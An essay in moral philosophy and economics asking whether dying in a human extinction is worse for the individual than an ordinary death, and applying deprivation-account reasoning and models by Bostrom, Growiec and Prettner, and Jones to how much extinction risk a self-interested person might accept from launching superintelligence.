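# Is Human Extinction Worse for a Self-Interested Person Than Ordinary Death?

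## What the question asks and the ideas it rests on

Human extinction means that every living person dies and no new people follow. The question here is whether extinction is worse than an ordinary death for a person who dies in it, counting only how that person's own life goes. Philosophers call concern for how one's own life goes self-regarding. Most writing on extinction instead concerns how bad it would be for the world, or for the generations who would never exist.

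A healthy woman of 40 could die in her sleep tonight in either of two ways. She could die alone, of an undetected aneurysm, and the world would carry on without her. Or she could die at the same minute, just as painlessly, along with everyone else on Earth. Eight billion deaths are plainly worse than one, and the world would also lose whatever good the human future holds. The question is whether, leaving those two facts aside, dying with everyone else is worse *for her* than dying alone.

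Extinction can mean the process of dying out or the state of being extinct. In the process, the last people die, which might take a week of violence or a century of aging without births. The state is the world without people that follows. Philosophers disagree about whether that state is bad even for the world. Some think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths, others think the lost future outweighs those many times over, and a few think an empty world would be an improvement. None of these positions settles whether the state is bad for the 40-year-old. The process could certainly hurt her, since she might watch her children die or spend her last months knowing that no one would come after them. But in the example she dies asleep and without warning, so her last evening is the same whether or not everyone else dies too. If dying with everyone is worse for her, it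 must be because of a state of the world that begins when she is gone.

### Epicurus and the deprivation account

Epicurus and Lucretius held that nothing can be bad for a person who no longer exists. Epicurus, a Greek philosopher (341–270 BC) who held that pleasure is the only thing good for a person in itself, wrote in a letter that death has not come while we exist, and that once it comes we no longer exist. Lucretius, the Roman poet who took up his philosophy, concluded that nothing can make us feel anything after death, not even "if earth shall be mingled with sea, and sea with sky". This conclusion applies directly to human extinction.

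The reconstruction of the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) runs, slightly shortened, like this:

1. Only pleasant experiences are good for a person in themselves, and only painful ones are bad.
2. Death is not an experience, so it is not bad in itself.
3. Anything else is bad for a person only if it brings her something bad in itself.
4. The dead have no experiences, so death brings them none.
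5. Death is therefore neither good nor bad for the person who dies.

This argument is about being dead, so a painful process of dying can still be bad. Step 3 looks like the weakest premise, because things can be good or bad for people through what they prevent. A surgeon's anaesthetic is good for the patient because it spares her pain, even if it gives her no pleasure, and the same drug is bad for someone who sleeps through an occasion she would have loved. So even a hedonist should think that death usually harms people, since it prevents pleasure. Broome (2008), in *What is your life worth?*, argues that Epicurus was right that there is no time at which death harms you, but wrong to infer that death does not harm you.

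For someone who accepts Epicurus's view that death does not harm the person who dies, neither extinction nor ordinary death is bad, so neither is worse. The same view removes most of the attraction of a longer life. Epicurus thought the wise seek the most pleasant time, not merely the longest, and Lucretius pointed out that a man who outlives many generations will still be dead for just as long. An Epicurean therefore has little self-interested reason either to fear extinction or to risk it for extra centuries of life.

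The standard reply to Epicurus builds on the point about prevention. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argued that if death is an evil, it must be because of what it takes away. On the deprivation account, death is bad for the person who dies because, and to the extent that, it deprives her of good life she would otherwise have had. Keats, who died at 25, lost more than Tolstoy, who died at 82, because he lost decades that Tolstoy got. Death is not a bad condition that people go on suffering, since Shakespeare has been dead much longer than Proust but has not had a larger share of the evil. Death is also not bad for a person whose remaining years would have been so miserable that dying spares her more than it takes from her.

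Nagel's most persuasive case is a brain injury that reduces an intelligent adult to the mental state of a contented infant. He does not suffer or mind his condition, yet something terrible has happened to him, which we can see only by comparing his condition with the life he could have had. A critic can still ask *when* a dead person is worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on death, one answer, from Fred Feldman in 1991, is that the badness of a death is a timeless truth. It is always true that a life of 40 years held less good than the same life would have held at 80, just as it is always true that 6 is less than 7.

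Lucretius also objected that nobody minds the endless time before their birth, so nobody should mind the time after death. Nagel replied that a later death would have given the same person more life, whereas a much earlier birth would have produced somebody else. He admitted some unease in a footnote, because this reply seemed too sophisticated to explain such a simple difference in attitude.

A little notation shows what the deprivation account implies for the 40-year-old. Let $L$ be the value to her of the life she would have if nothing happened tonight, $A$ the value of her life if she dies alone tonight, and $X$ its value if she dies tonight with everyone else. Dying alone costs her $L - A$. Dying with everyone costs her $L - X$. The difference is

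$$(L - X) - (L - A) = A - X.$$

She loses her remaining forty or so years either way, so they cancel out. That leaves two lives to compare, which feel exactly the same from the inside and end at the same moment, but the world continues after one and is empty after the other. The equal-cost claim is that $A = X$, meaning that dying in an extinction event is no worse for the person who dies than dying alone at the same moment. If $X$ is lower than $A$, the gap is an extinction penalty, $E$, which can conveniently be measured in years of her life.

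$L$ is most sensibly defined by comparison with the life she would have had if the catastrophe had not happened, since that is what a person gives up by risking a catastrophe. If we instead compared her death with being the only survivor, we would reach the perverse conclusion that extinction is a mild death for her, because life in an empty world would be dreadful and death would deprive her of very little.

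### Three theories of what makes a life go well

Whether $A$ and $X$ can differ depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Parfit (1984) sorted the answers into three kinds in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, and this classification has become standard.

Hedonists think that the best life for a person is the happiest one. Parfit's refined version ranks experiences by the person's own preferences. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confused and euphoric, so on this version thinking in torment was better for him. Both versions count only experiences, and the dead have none, so a hedonist has to accept the equal-cost claim for the 40-year-old and set $E$ at zero.

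The usual objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person whatever experiences she most valued, such as writing a great novel, without her actually doing these things. Many people think that a life on the machine would lack something, however good it felt. Srinivasan makes a similar point in *After the Meteor Strike* with everyday examples. People want their lovers to be faithful, not just excellent at pretending, and they want their children to be happy after their own deaths. These examples do not quickly refute hedonism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, the hedonist's best reply is that the intuitions behind the objection may themselves promote pleasure, because people who believe that their activities matter for their own sake tend to enjoy them more.

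Desire theorists think that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, whether or not she finds out. On this view, how bad extinction is for her depends on which of her desires count. If they all do, extinction is a heavy loss to anyone who wants humanity to survive. Parfit rejected the version that counts every desire, using the case of a stranger with what seems to be a fatal disease. Someone meets the stranger once and strongly wants him to recover. Years later the stranger does recover, but the well-wisher doesn't know. It is hard to believe that the recovery made the well-wisher's own life go better.

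Parfit took more seriously what he called the Success Theory, on which only desires about one's own life count. He imagined an exile who can never again hear news of his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, this is not bad for the exile, however much he would have grieved. But if their lives go wrong partly because of mistakes he made in raising them, that is bad for him, because he wanted to be a successful parent and was not. Parfit argued that it makes no difference whether the children's lives go wrong before or after the exile dies, since he would never find out in either case.

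Suppose the 40-year-old wants humanity to flourish for another million years, and also wants to have founded a school that outlasts her. If humanity goes extinct tonight, neither wish will be fulfilled. On the Success Theory, only the defeat of her wish about the school lowers $X$, because her wish for humanity is not about her own life. She cannot avoid this result by wanting to be *someone whose species survives*. Parfit considered the same move for the exile, who might say he wants to live the life of a man whose children prosper, and replied that this is not really a desire about his own life.

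Even this restricted penalty is disputed. Ernest Partridge objected in 1981 that no event after death can alter any moment of a person's life. George Pitcher argued in 1984 that the later event doesn't need to alter anything, because it makes it already true during a person's life that her desire will fail, and she is worse off while she has that desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on death covers both positions. On Pitcher's view, the founder of the doomed school is already somewhat unfortunate while she is planning its timetable. Readers who find that absurd have a reason to keep $E$ at or near zero even if they reject hedonism.

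Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, moral goodness, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. Later events seem unable to affect most of these. If she knew something at 40, for example, nothing that happens after her death changes that. Achievement and parenthood are less secure. David Velleman has argued that later events can change the meaning of earlier ones, and so the value of the life that contains them. If he is right, the end of humanity could lower the value of a career whose point lay in its successors. Both desire theories and list theories therefore leave room for a positive $E$, but neither fixes its size.

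### The extinction gamble

An extinction gamble is a choice that risks everyone's death, including one's own, for a chance of a much longer or better life. A person's acceptable risk is the highest probability of extinction at which the gamble still has a higher expected value for her than refusing it. If $E$ is zero, a person who will die of old age anyway can treat the gamble like a dangerous operation with a large payoff, and her acceptable risk could be very high.

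Advanced AI has made this a practical question. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that superintelligence might kill everyone or might cure ageing, and compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who at 58 worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, finds the case for racing ahead abhorrent.

Bostrom's calculation takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which counts the interests of everyone now alive. He leaves for later work the impersonal perspective, which also counts people who might exist in future. Self-interest is narrower than either because it counts only one life, so his calculation is not strictly about self-interest. As Bostrom grants, the same choice does not benefit everyone now alive. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and should favour an earlier launch,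 while the young and comfortable have less reason to hurry. A risk that is worth taking on average may therefore be a bad bet for a 40-year-old and a good one for her 85-year-old father. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) argues that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

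Self-interest in this sense does not require indifference to other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being, one person's well-being can depend on a friend's without consisting of it. If her daughter's death would ruin the 40-year-old's own life, that harm counts as a loss to her, while the years of life the daughter loses count as a loss to the daughter.

How much risk of extinction the 40-year-old could sensibly accept for her own sake turns on several points:

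- Whether events after her death can make her life worse, and if they can, whether the end of humanity is among them.
- Whether her ordinary projects need a human future. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks that people would lose much of what gives their lives meaning if they knew that humanity would soon end; his critics think a life can go well regardless.
- Whether the dismay people feel at humanity's end reflects a loss to themselves or concern for others, and on which side love for one's own children falls.
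- Whether someone alive centuries from now, with few of her present memories and attachments, would still be her in the way that matters. If not, the prize is smaller than it looks.
- Whether a failed gamble always kills. A catastrophe that left her alive in a condition worse than death would lower her acceptable risk even if $E$ were zero.
- How she would fare in the meantime if she came to expect the end.
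- How large $E$ is beside the years on offer. A penalty of ten years hardly matters against a prize of a thousand, and matters a good deal more against a prize of twenty.

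## The case that extinction costs an individual no more than any other death

The equal-cost claim follows from the deprivation account and two further premises. For the 40-year-old who dies in her sleep, the argument runs:

1. A death costs the person who dies the difference between the life she would otherwise have had and the life she has had.
2. The life she would otherwise have had is the same whether she dies alone or with everyone else.
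3. Nothing that happens after she dies makes the life she has had better or worse for her.
4. So dying with everyone else costs her exactly what dying alone at the same moment would cost her.

Premise 1 is the deprivation account. Premise 2 is less trivial than it looks because it depends on what "otherwise" means, which is hard to define. Premise 3 is the most controversial.

### Dying at the same age and dying of old age

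A 35-year-old who can expect 45 more good years loses all of them if she dies today, whether a car crash kills her or an asteroid kills everybody. An 85-year-old who can expect five more good years loses five either way.

The claim that extinction is no worse for an individual than any other death compares two deaths at the same moment. It does not imply that extinction is no worse than the death of old age people face anyway. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people should develop artificial general intelligence even at a substantial risk of extinction, which he calls "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". This is nearly right for the 85-year-old, who would lose five years to extinction today, but badly wrong for the 35-year-old, who would lose 45. A fatal car crash at 35 also only brings forward a death that was already going to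 happen, and the 45 lost years are the whole reason it is a disaster.

Decker is also relaxed because he thinks death doesn't matter to us at all once it has occurred. But this is Epicurus's view again, and it removes the reason to gamble for extra years along with the reason to fear extinction. In *Death and the Value of Life*, McMahan offers people who find Epicurus convincing a way to avoid this result. They can hold that living on is good for a person even though dying is not bad for her, just as coming into existence can be good for someone even though nobody suffers by never existing. On this view, death still prevents something that would have been good for her, so she has a reason to avoid it. That reason applies as much to the 45 years an extinction would take from the 35-year-old as to the extra centuries that advanced AI might give her, so she has to count both.

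A more interesting argument that dying in an extinction is no worse than dying of old age is that dying of old age is itself a terrible loss. Nagel thought that if there is no limit to how much life it would be good to have, a bad end may be in store for everybody. McMahan replied that we should compare a death with what would in fact have happened without it, not with any life we can imagine. A man who dies of a heart attack at the biological limit of human life would soon have died of something else, so he loses little by the heart attack. McMahan agreed that the man has missed out on a great deal, but blamed this on ageing, disease and physical vulnerability together. He also excluded comparisons with a world where ageing had stopped, because he thought such a world too unlike ours.

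Someone who expects AI to cure ageing soon has reason to think she would lose far more by dying. If she would otherwise live for a thousand years, she would lose more than nine hundred of them by dying at 80, and even more by dying at 35. But at any given age, she would lose the same number of years whether she died in a crash or in an extinction.

Nor does the claim depend on simply adding up years. Broome, in *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life*, writes the goodness of a whole life as a function of how good it is at each time:

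$$G = G(g_1, g_2, \ldots, g_n).$$

On the simplest theory, $G$ is the sum of the $g$'s, and the 35-year-old loses 45 years' worth of good. On another theory, $G$ is their average, so she loses almost nothing if her remaining years would have been about as good as her past ones. Other theories give extra weight to late years, or count a life as better if it improves over time. These theories have very different implications for how bad it is to die at 35. But on every one of them, two lives with the same $g$'s have the same $G$, so extinction is no worse for her than an ordinary death at the same age unless it changes one of the $g$'s.

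Broome allows that if someone works hard on a project that succeeds years later, the success might make the earlier years of work better. He describes this as a sort of backwards causation of goodness. He also allows that some good features of a life, such as its coherence, may not belong to any particular time. So someone who thinks extinction is worse for an individual than an ordinary death can either say which past years of the person's life get worse when humanity ends, or name a good feature of the life as a whole that humanity's end destroys.

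### Which alternative to compare a death with

Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley, two leading defenders of the deprivation account, compare the world in which a person dies with the nearest possible world, meaning the one most like ours, in which she does not die at that time. Garcia and Braun (2022) explain in *Reconciling the Deprivation Account with the Final Badness of Death* that the value of her death is the good in her actual life minus the good in her life in that nearest world. If every year is equally good, and the 35-year-old killed in a car crash would otherwise have lived to 80, the value of her death is 35 minus 80, a loss of 45 years.

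This rule gives the wrong result for extinctions. Suppose an engineered virus kills everyone tonight. A world in which a rare mutation saves the 40-year-old differs from ours by one gene, while a world in which nobody ever made the virus differs much more. The nearest world in which she survives tonight is therefore probably one where she wakes up alone on Earth, and compared with that life, dying in the extinction looks like a mild death. Premise 2 then fails, because if she alone had died, she would have lost forty years of ordinary life.

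McMahan found the same fault in the rule when he considered ordinary deaths. In one of his cases, a soldier named Ivan shoots a young cavalry officer during the charge of the Light Brigade. If Ivan had missed, another soldier, Boris, would have shot the officer a few seconds later. If we measure the officer's loss by what would have happened had Ivan missed, he lost only a few seconds of life, which is implausible.

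Another pair of cases shows that it would be wrong to fix this by ignoring every other threat to the person's life. A bus runs over and kills Joe, who is 29 and a half, and Schmoe, who has just turned 30. An autopsy finds that Joe had a silent disease that would have killed him within two months. It seems that Joe lost less than Schmoe by being run over, and that someone who knew about the disease and could save only one of them should save Schmoe.

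McMahan's solution is to imagine that none of the causes in the chain leading to the death had occurred, nor anything that could not have happened without them. Without the chain that led to Ivan's shot, there would have been no battle and no Crimean War, so Boris would not have been a threat and the officer loses decades of life. Joe would still have his disease without the chain that led to the bus accident, so he loses two months.

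Extinction is like the cavalry charge. If the 40-year-old had not caught the virus from her neighbour, she would have caught it from her husband, but both threats come from the making of the virus. If it had never been made, she would have lived to about 80. She therefore loses about forty years, the same as if she alone had died, of an aneurysm.

The rule gives a strange result when an ordinary death comes just before an extinction. Suppose a bus kills a woman on Monday and the virus kills everyone else on Friday. Without the bus accident she would have lived until Friday, so the bus deprived her of four days, while her twin sister, who died on Friday, lost forty years. But it would be perverse to call her luckier than her sister. McMahan's remarks about Joe apply to her too. Her real misfortune is that she has no future, and the bus and the virus are together responsible for that. So when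 we assess the claim that extinction deprives a person of no more than any other death does, we have to compare extinction with a lone death in a world that would have carried on. Otherwise we change $L$, the life she would have had, as well as the manner of her death.

A harder problem is deciding how far back to trace the causes of a death. McMahan's rule removes causes but leaves background conditions in place, such as the oxygen that Ivan breathed, and he admits that he has no analysis of the difference and relies on intuition to draw it. Suppose an AI system kills everyone because of a flaw in its training. If we imagine away only the flaw, the same system might have cured ageing, in which case the 35-year-old has lost hundreds of years. If we imagine away the decision to build the system, she has lost 45 years.

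A person can decide whether to take a risk without settling this. Broome points out that she only needs to list the lives she might have under each option, judge how good each would be, and weight them by their probabilities. She never has to work out what would have happened if she had not died. For someone considering an extinction gamble, refusing gives her $L$, winning gives her some much longer life, and losing gives her $X$. The problem of comparison affects how sorry we should feel for the victims of an extinction, but not whether $X$ is lower than $A$, which is all she needs to know to decide whether to treat the risk like a private one.

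### Growiec and Prettner's model

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, worked out what follows if people do treat the two risks alike. In their model humanity dies out in each period with probability $M$. If it survives, each individual dies with probability $m$, whatever her age. A person's chance of getting through a period is therefore $(1-m)(1-M)$, and the expected value of her lifetime consumption is

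$$EU_0 = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (1-m)^t(1-M)^t\,u(c_t),$$

where $u(c_t)$ is what she gets out of consuming $c_t$ in period $t$. The two probabilities enter the formula in exactly the same way. When they are small, she discounts the future at a rate of about $m + M$ per period, because that is roughly her chance of not being there to enjoy it.

Suppose $m$ is 2% a year and $M$ is zero, so she can expect to live another fifty years. An extinction risk of 0.5% a year cuts this to about forty. So would a dangerous job that added a separate 0.5% chance of dying each year. If she is selfish, she should pay the same to eliminate either risk.

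The model is not independent evidence that extinction is no worse for an individual than any other death, because it assumes that a selfish person cares only about her own consumption while she is alive. This excludes the possibility that extinction makes her life worse in some other way. The model is more useful for showing what has to change before one risk is worse for her than the other.

The extinction risk $M$ and the individual risk of death $m$ affect her differently when she cares about her descendants. If $b$ is the birth rate, the total utility of her dynasty is multiplied each period by $(1-M)(1-m)(1+b)$. When the population is constant, $(1-m)(1+b)=1$, so births fully make up for individual deaths and the factor is just $1-M$. No birth rate can make up for extinction, because it leaves nobody to have children.

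Growiec and Prettner also consider an evolutionary version, in which copies of a person's genes are what matters. A child carries only half of a parent's genes, so births make up for only part of the loss from deaths. The parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how large that part is. The last column uses the numbers from the example above and, for illustration, sets $\alpha$ to one half.

| Whose utility counts | Discount factor per period, constant population | Yearly discount if $m$ = 2% and $M$ = 0.5% |
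|---|---|---|
| The individual alone | $(1-M)(1-m)$ | 2.5% |
| Her genetic lineage | $(1-M)(1-m)^{1-\alpha}$ | 1.5% |
| Her dynasty | $1-M$ | 0.5% |

For the head of a dynasty, a 0.5% extinction risk is the only reason to discount the future, while for a selfish person it is a fifth of the reason. With a constant population, this holds whether the dynasty's head cares about her descendants' total or average utility. The model shows that for anyone who counts her descendants' lives along with her own, extinction is much worse than her own death. It does not cover whether caring about descendants is part of self-interest.

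The paradox in the title is that someone who comes to believe extinction is more likely will discount the future more heavily, and so be less willing to pay now for safety later. If the extinction risk is 0.5% a year, the formula for the selfish individual implies that permanently cutting it by 0.1 percentage points gives the woman with a 2% death rate about 1.6 more years of expected life. If the risk is 5% a year, the same cut gives her about 0.2 years. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for interventions that people believe would substantially lower the risk, because people would then revise $M$ back down and become more patient.

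A high personal death rate has the same effect. If $m$ is 20%, which gives a life expectancy of about five years, cutting the extinction risk from 0.5% to 0.4% adds about one week to it. A purely selfish 85-year-old would therefore have little reason to pay for protection against extinction, just as she would have little reason to pay for a safer car.

### What a death may cost besides the lost years

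Some philosophers think death is bad for reasons beyond the years it takes away. Those reasons threaten the claim that extinction and ordinary death are equally bad for an individual only if they make dying with everyone else better or worse than dying while others live on.

Kamm, in *Almost Over*, argues that it is bad for a person to be over for good. She imagines a man who can either live his last year now or spend a century in a coma first. He gets the same amount of good life either way, but he prefers the coma because it postpones the time when he will be gone forever. Kamm thinks the deprivation account cannot explain why this preference makes sense. In earlier work she called the permanent end he wants to postpone the "extinction factor", meaning the man's own extinction, not humanity's. A sceptic can reply that his preference is a mistake, because he would get nothing from the century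 in the coma and would wake up among strangers.

Even if Kamm is right, being gone forever is equally bad for the 40-year-old whether or not the world continues, so it doesn't make extinction worse for her than an ordinary death. The nearest thing to an exception is the small chance that a continuing civilisation could one day revive someone whose body or brain it had preserved. Extinction removes that chance, making her death slightly more final. But this is a loss of possible future years, which the deprivation account already covers, and it matters only to someone who thinks revival is realistic.

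Kamm also thinks that a person's past affects how bad her death is. She considers it worse to die at 20 with five good years to come than at 50 with twenty to come, because the 20-year-old will have had so much less. Cholbi (2022), in *Review, F.M. Kamm, Almost Over*, suspects that the deprivation account can explain this, since it compares whole lives, including how good they have already been. Either way, the past can matter when we compare the deaths of different people, but it can't make extinction worse for someone than an ordinary death on the same night, because her past would be the same in both cases.

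The more serious objections are to premise 3, that nothing after her death affects how good her life was for her. The simplest defence of this premise is what McMahan calls the Wide Experience Requirement, on which an event can be bad for someone only if it makes a difference to her conscious experience. Death meets this condition because it ends her experience, but the emptiness of the world afterwards makes no difference to her experience. One can therefore accept that death is bad for her and deny that extinction makes it worse, without claiming that pleasure is the only good.

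But the requirement has the same problem as hedonism with people who are deceived and never find out. McMahan imagines a man on holiday on a remote island whose life's work collapses back home on Friday. The news would reach him on Monday, but a shark kills him on Sunday. Many people think the collapse was a misfortune for him even though he never heard of it. McMahan argues that if they are right, it is hard to believe the collapse would have been no misfortune had it happened shortly after the shark attack. The same reasoning applies if the work collapses because everybody who could have used it is dead. I find the case persuasive for someone whose work had a definite purpose that extinction defeats, but it gives no reason to think that a person without such a project loses more from extinction than from any other death.

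As Srinivasan notes, people care whether their friends will remember them fondly. If being remembered and mourned is good for the dead, someone who dies in an extinction loses that good. But so does a hermit, or a woman whose family and friends all die with her in a shipwreck. Even the best-loved people are remembered at first hand for only a few decades. So this loss could make extinction worse for a person than a typical death, but no worse than some ordinary deaths, and few people would give up many years of life to avoid it.

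There are also reasons to think that dying with everyone might be slightly better for a person than dying alone. One is that if everyone dies at once, nobody is left to grieve. But this spares grief only for the people who would have outlived her, and they die too. It does nothing for the woman herself, since, as Broome observes, when a husband dies, his wife loses him but he does not lose her. Over the next 45 years the 35-year-old would probably have buried her parents and perhaps her husband, but a car crash today would spare her those griefs as well as an asteroid would.

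The other reason to think extinction is less bad for her than an ordinary death is that people hate the idea of the world going on without them, and extinction leaves nothing to miss. This again compares her death with survival in a dead world, but she loses her whole ordinary future either way. Other people enjoying the future adds to her loss only if being left out makes her own life worse. Anyone who believes that should set her extinction penalty $E$ below zero.

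## The case for risking extinction to gain a much longer life

If the 40-year-old loses only the years she would otherwise have lived when she dies with everyone else, she can judge an extinction gamble by comparing her expected years of life with and without it. Bostrom makes this comparison for the average person alive today. He concludes that launching superintelligence immediately would raise that person's life expectancy even if the launch had a 96% chance of killing everyone.

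### Bostrom's threshold

His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. He assumes that without it, the average person has 40 more years to live, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 more years on average, since 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400.

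Let $x$ be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives her 1,400 years with probability $1-x$ and nothing otherwise, so it raises her life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx 97\%.$$

Bostrom regards 1,400 years as a conservative estimate. Superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill healthy young people. He also leaves out more radical possibilities, such as copying a mind onto a computer.

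The general version also allows for life getting better. Let $m_0$ be a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence and $m_1$ her yearly risk after a successful launch. Let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be how good a year of life is before and after. Someone with a constant yearly risk $m$ lives another $1/m$ years on average, so her quality-adjusted life expectancy is $q_0/m_0$ if nobody launches and $q_1/m_1$ if a launch succeeds. Launching is better for her if

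$$(1-x)\,\frac{q_1}{m_1} > \frac{q_0}{m_0} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}.$$

With $m_0 = 1/40$, $m_1 = 1/1400$ and no change in quality, this gives 97% again. Bostrom also considers a much smaller prize of only 20 extra years, perhaps because ageing proves hard to stop. Then $m_1$ is $1/60$ and the condition gives these cut-offs:

| How good a year is after launch | Acceptable risk for 1,400 years | Acceptable risk for 60 years |
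|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97% | 33% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 67% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93% |

The acceptable risk is also higher for people with less to lose. An 85-year-old with five years left should accept up to an 80% risk for 20 extra years, because a 20% chance that the launch succeeds and he lives 25 years gives him the same five years on average.

These sums count failure as zero years, which treats extinction as exactly as bad for a self-interested person as dying alone. If extinction were worse for her, failure would count as less than zero and every figure in the table would be lower. Bostrom adds in a footnote that $x$ can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, so a 97% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people. The two are equivalent for someone who cares only about her own years and has no idea whether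 she would be among the survivors. Most people would refuse to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries, but presumably for moral reasons, not because the odds are bad for them.

He also thinks the tolerable risk of *misaligned* superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with ours, could be higher than the tolerable risk of extinction, perhaps as high as 100%, because a misaligned system might not kill everybody. This assumes that the survivors would have lives worth living, but some AI catastrophes might leave them worse off than dead.

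### Why surgery and not Russian roulette

Bostrom compares AI development to risky heart surgery. Critics often compare it to Russian roulette, which a person can survive by declining to play, but Bostrom points out that nobody alive today has such a safe option, since about 170,000 people die every day. The patient in his comparison has severe heart disease. Without an operation, she can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack that accumulates. The operation might kill her today, but if it succeeds she gets many more years in better health. Whether she should have it depends on her odds, her tolerance for risk, how much better her life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

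Refusing is not safe, as in the comparison. But the comparison makes the gamble look more attractive than it is for most people, because the heart patient has only months to lose and the 40-year-old has forty mostly good years. A closer analogy would be a healthy 40-year-old considering an operation that kills nine patients in ten and gives the tenth 1,400 years. Few people would have the operation, although the formula implies that she should, since a tenth of 1,400 years is 140, more than the forty she has left.

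Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, deny that the choice is between superintelligence now and never. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the book's website, they reply that superintelligence would kill the sick and dying people it is supposed to save. They argue that those people would probably have a better chance if humanity held back, because medical research can continue without superintelligence. This reply appeals entirely to self-interest. If the risk is 99%, launching gives the average person an expected 14 years instead of 40, so by Bostrom's own formula she should refuse. The disagreement here is about the size of the risk and what medicine could do without superintelligence.

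### Waiting for safer systems

People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's timing model the extinction risk starts at $p_0$ and shrinks at a rate $r$, while people go on dying at the ordinary rate $m_0$. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it improves the odds of a successful launch by more than it lowers a person's odds of being there. The best moment to launch comes when the remaining risk has fallen to

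$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}.$$

Suppose the risk shrinks by 10% a year, which makes $r$ about 0.105. A person with 40 years left should then want a launch once the risk is down to $P^*$, about 19%. If the risk is below that now, she should want an immediate launch, and if it is 50%, she should want to wait a little over nine years. Very fast and very slow progress both shorten the wait. If the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, she should want to wait about four years, until it is around 3%. If it shrinks by only 1% a year, waiting gains her so little that she should want to launch at once.

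So the 97% figure applies only if the choice is now or never. Being able to wait cuts the risk worth taking today to 19% in this example, and should cut it much further for a healthy 40-year-old. The model uses the same 2.5% yearly risk of dying for everyone, which is far too high for her. In a rich country her risk is around 0.2%, rising to about 0.5% in her mid-fifties, so she loses very little by waiting. The table applies the same formula to her and to an 85-year-old with five years left.

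| Person | Yearly risk of dying now | Acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Highest risk at which to launch today, if the risk shrinks 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father, 85 | 20% | 99.6% | 65% |
| Bostrom's average person | 2.5% | 97% | 19% |
| Healthy daughter, 40 | 0.2% | 97% | 1% |

If the risk of extinction today were 20%, the father should want to launch immediately, the average person should want to wait about eight months, and the daughter should want to wait about fifteen years, by which time the risk would be about 4%. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate, which hides the size of this difference between young and old.

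Her fifteen years depend on safety continuing to improve at the same pace. Bostrom expects most of the improvement to come in a burst once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test the real thing and use it to help with their work. He thinks the fastest gains might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of slower but still rapid ones. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." A longer pause makes more sense if medicine improves without superintelligence. If age-related decline fell by 90%, he calculates, people would lose no more by waiting fifty years than they now lose by waiting less than ten. But a world full of nearly superintelligent systems might become more dangerous, for example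 through new bioweapons, which would be a reason to hurry.

Bostrom also considers people who care less about benefits the further away they are, using a discount rate of 3% a year. At that rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years to such a person now, and 40 expected years are worth about 18, so the now-or-never threshold falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting changes the timing less. With a 50% risk that shrinks by 10% a year, the average person should wait about eleven years instead of nine. If life after superintelligence would be much better, discounting can shorten the wait, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. Bostrom also models diminishing returns to extra years with a mild curve from health economics, which makes long waits somewhat more common without changing the overall pattern.

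A 3% annual discount rate is a large assumption for someone deciding purely for her own sake. It implies that a year of her life a century from now matters to her about a twentieth as much as this one. She might defend it by saying that the person living that year would hardly be her. Without such a reason, it is hard to see why a good year should count for less just because it comes later.

### Longer life and the same units

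Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, started from a different benefit of AI, which is wealth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that the *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. He gave each person a yearly well-being of

$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $c$ is consumption, death counts as zero, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. He chose the constant $\bar{u}$ to match the finding that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year.

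In Jones's simplest model, AI raises growth to 10% a year and has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. If $\gamma$ is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, because consumption would rise 55-fold. If $\gamma$ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, they shouldn't start at all. Many economists think $\gamma$ is 2 or more, so Jones treats the cautious answers as more plausible.

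His second model has a single risk at the moment of adoption. AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and it may also halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The highest acceptable risks are:

| $\gamma$ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
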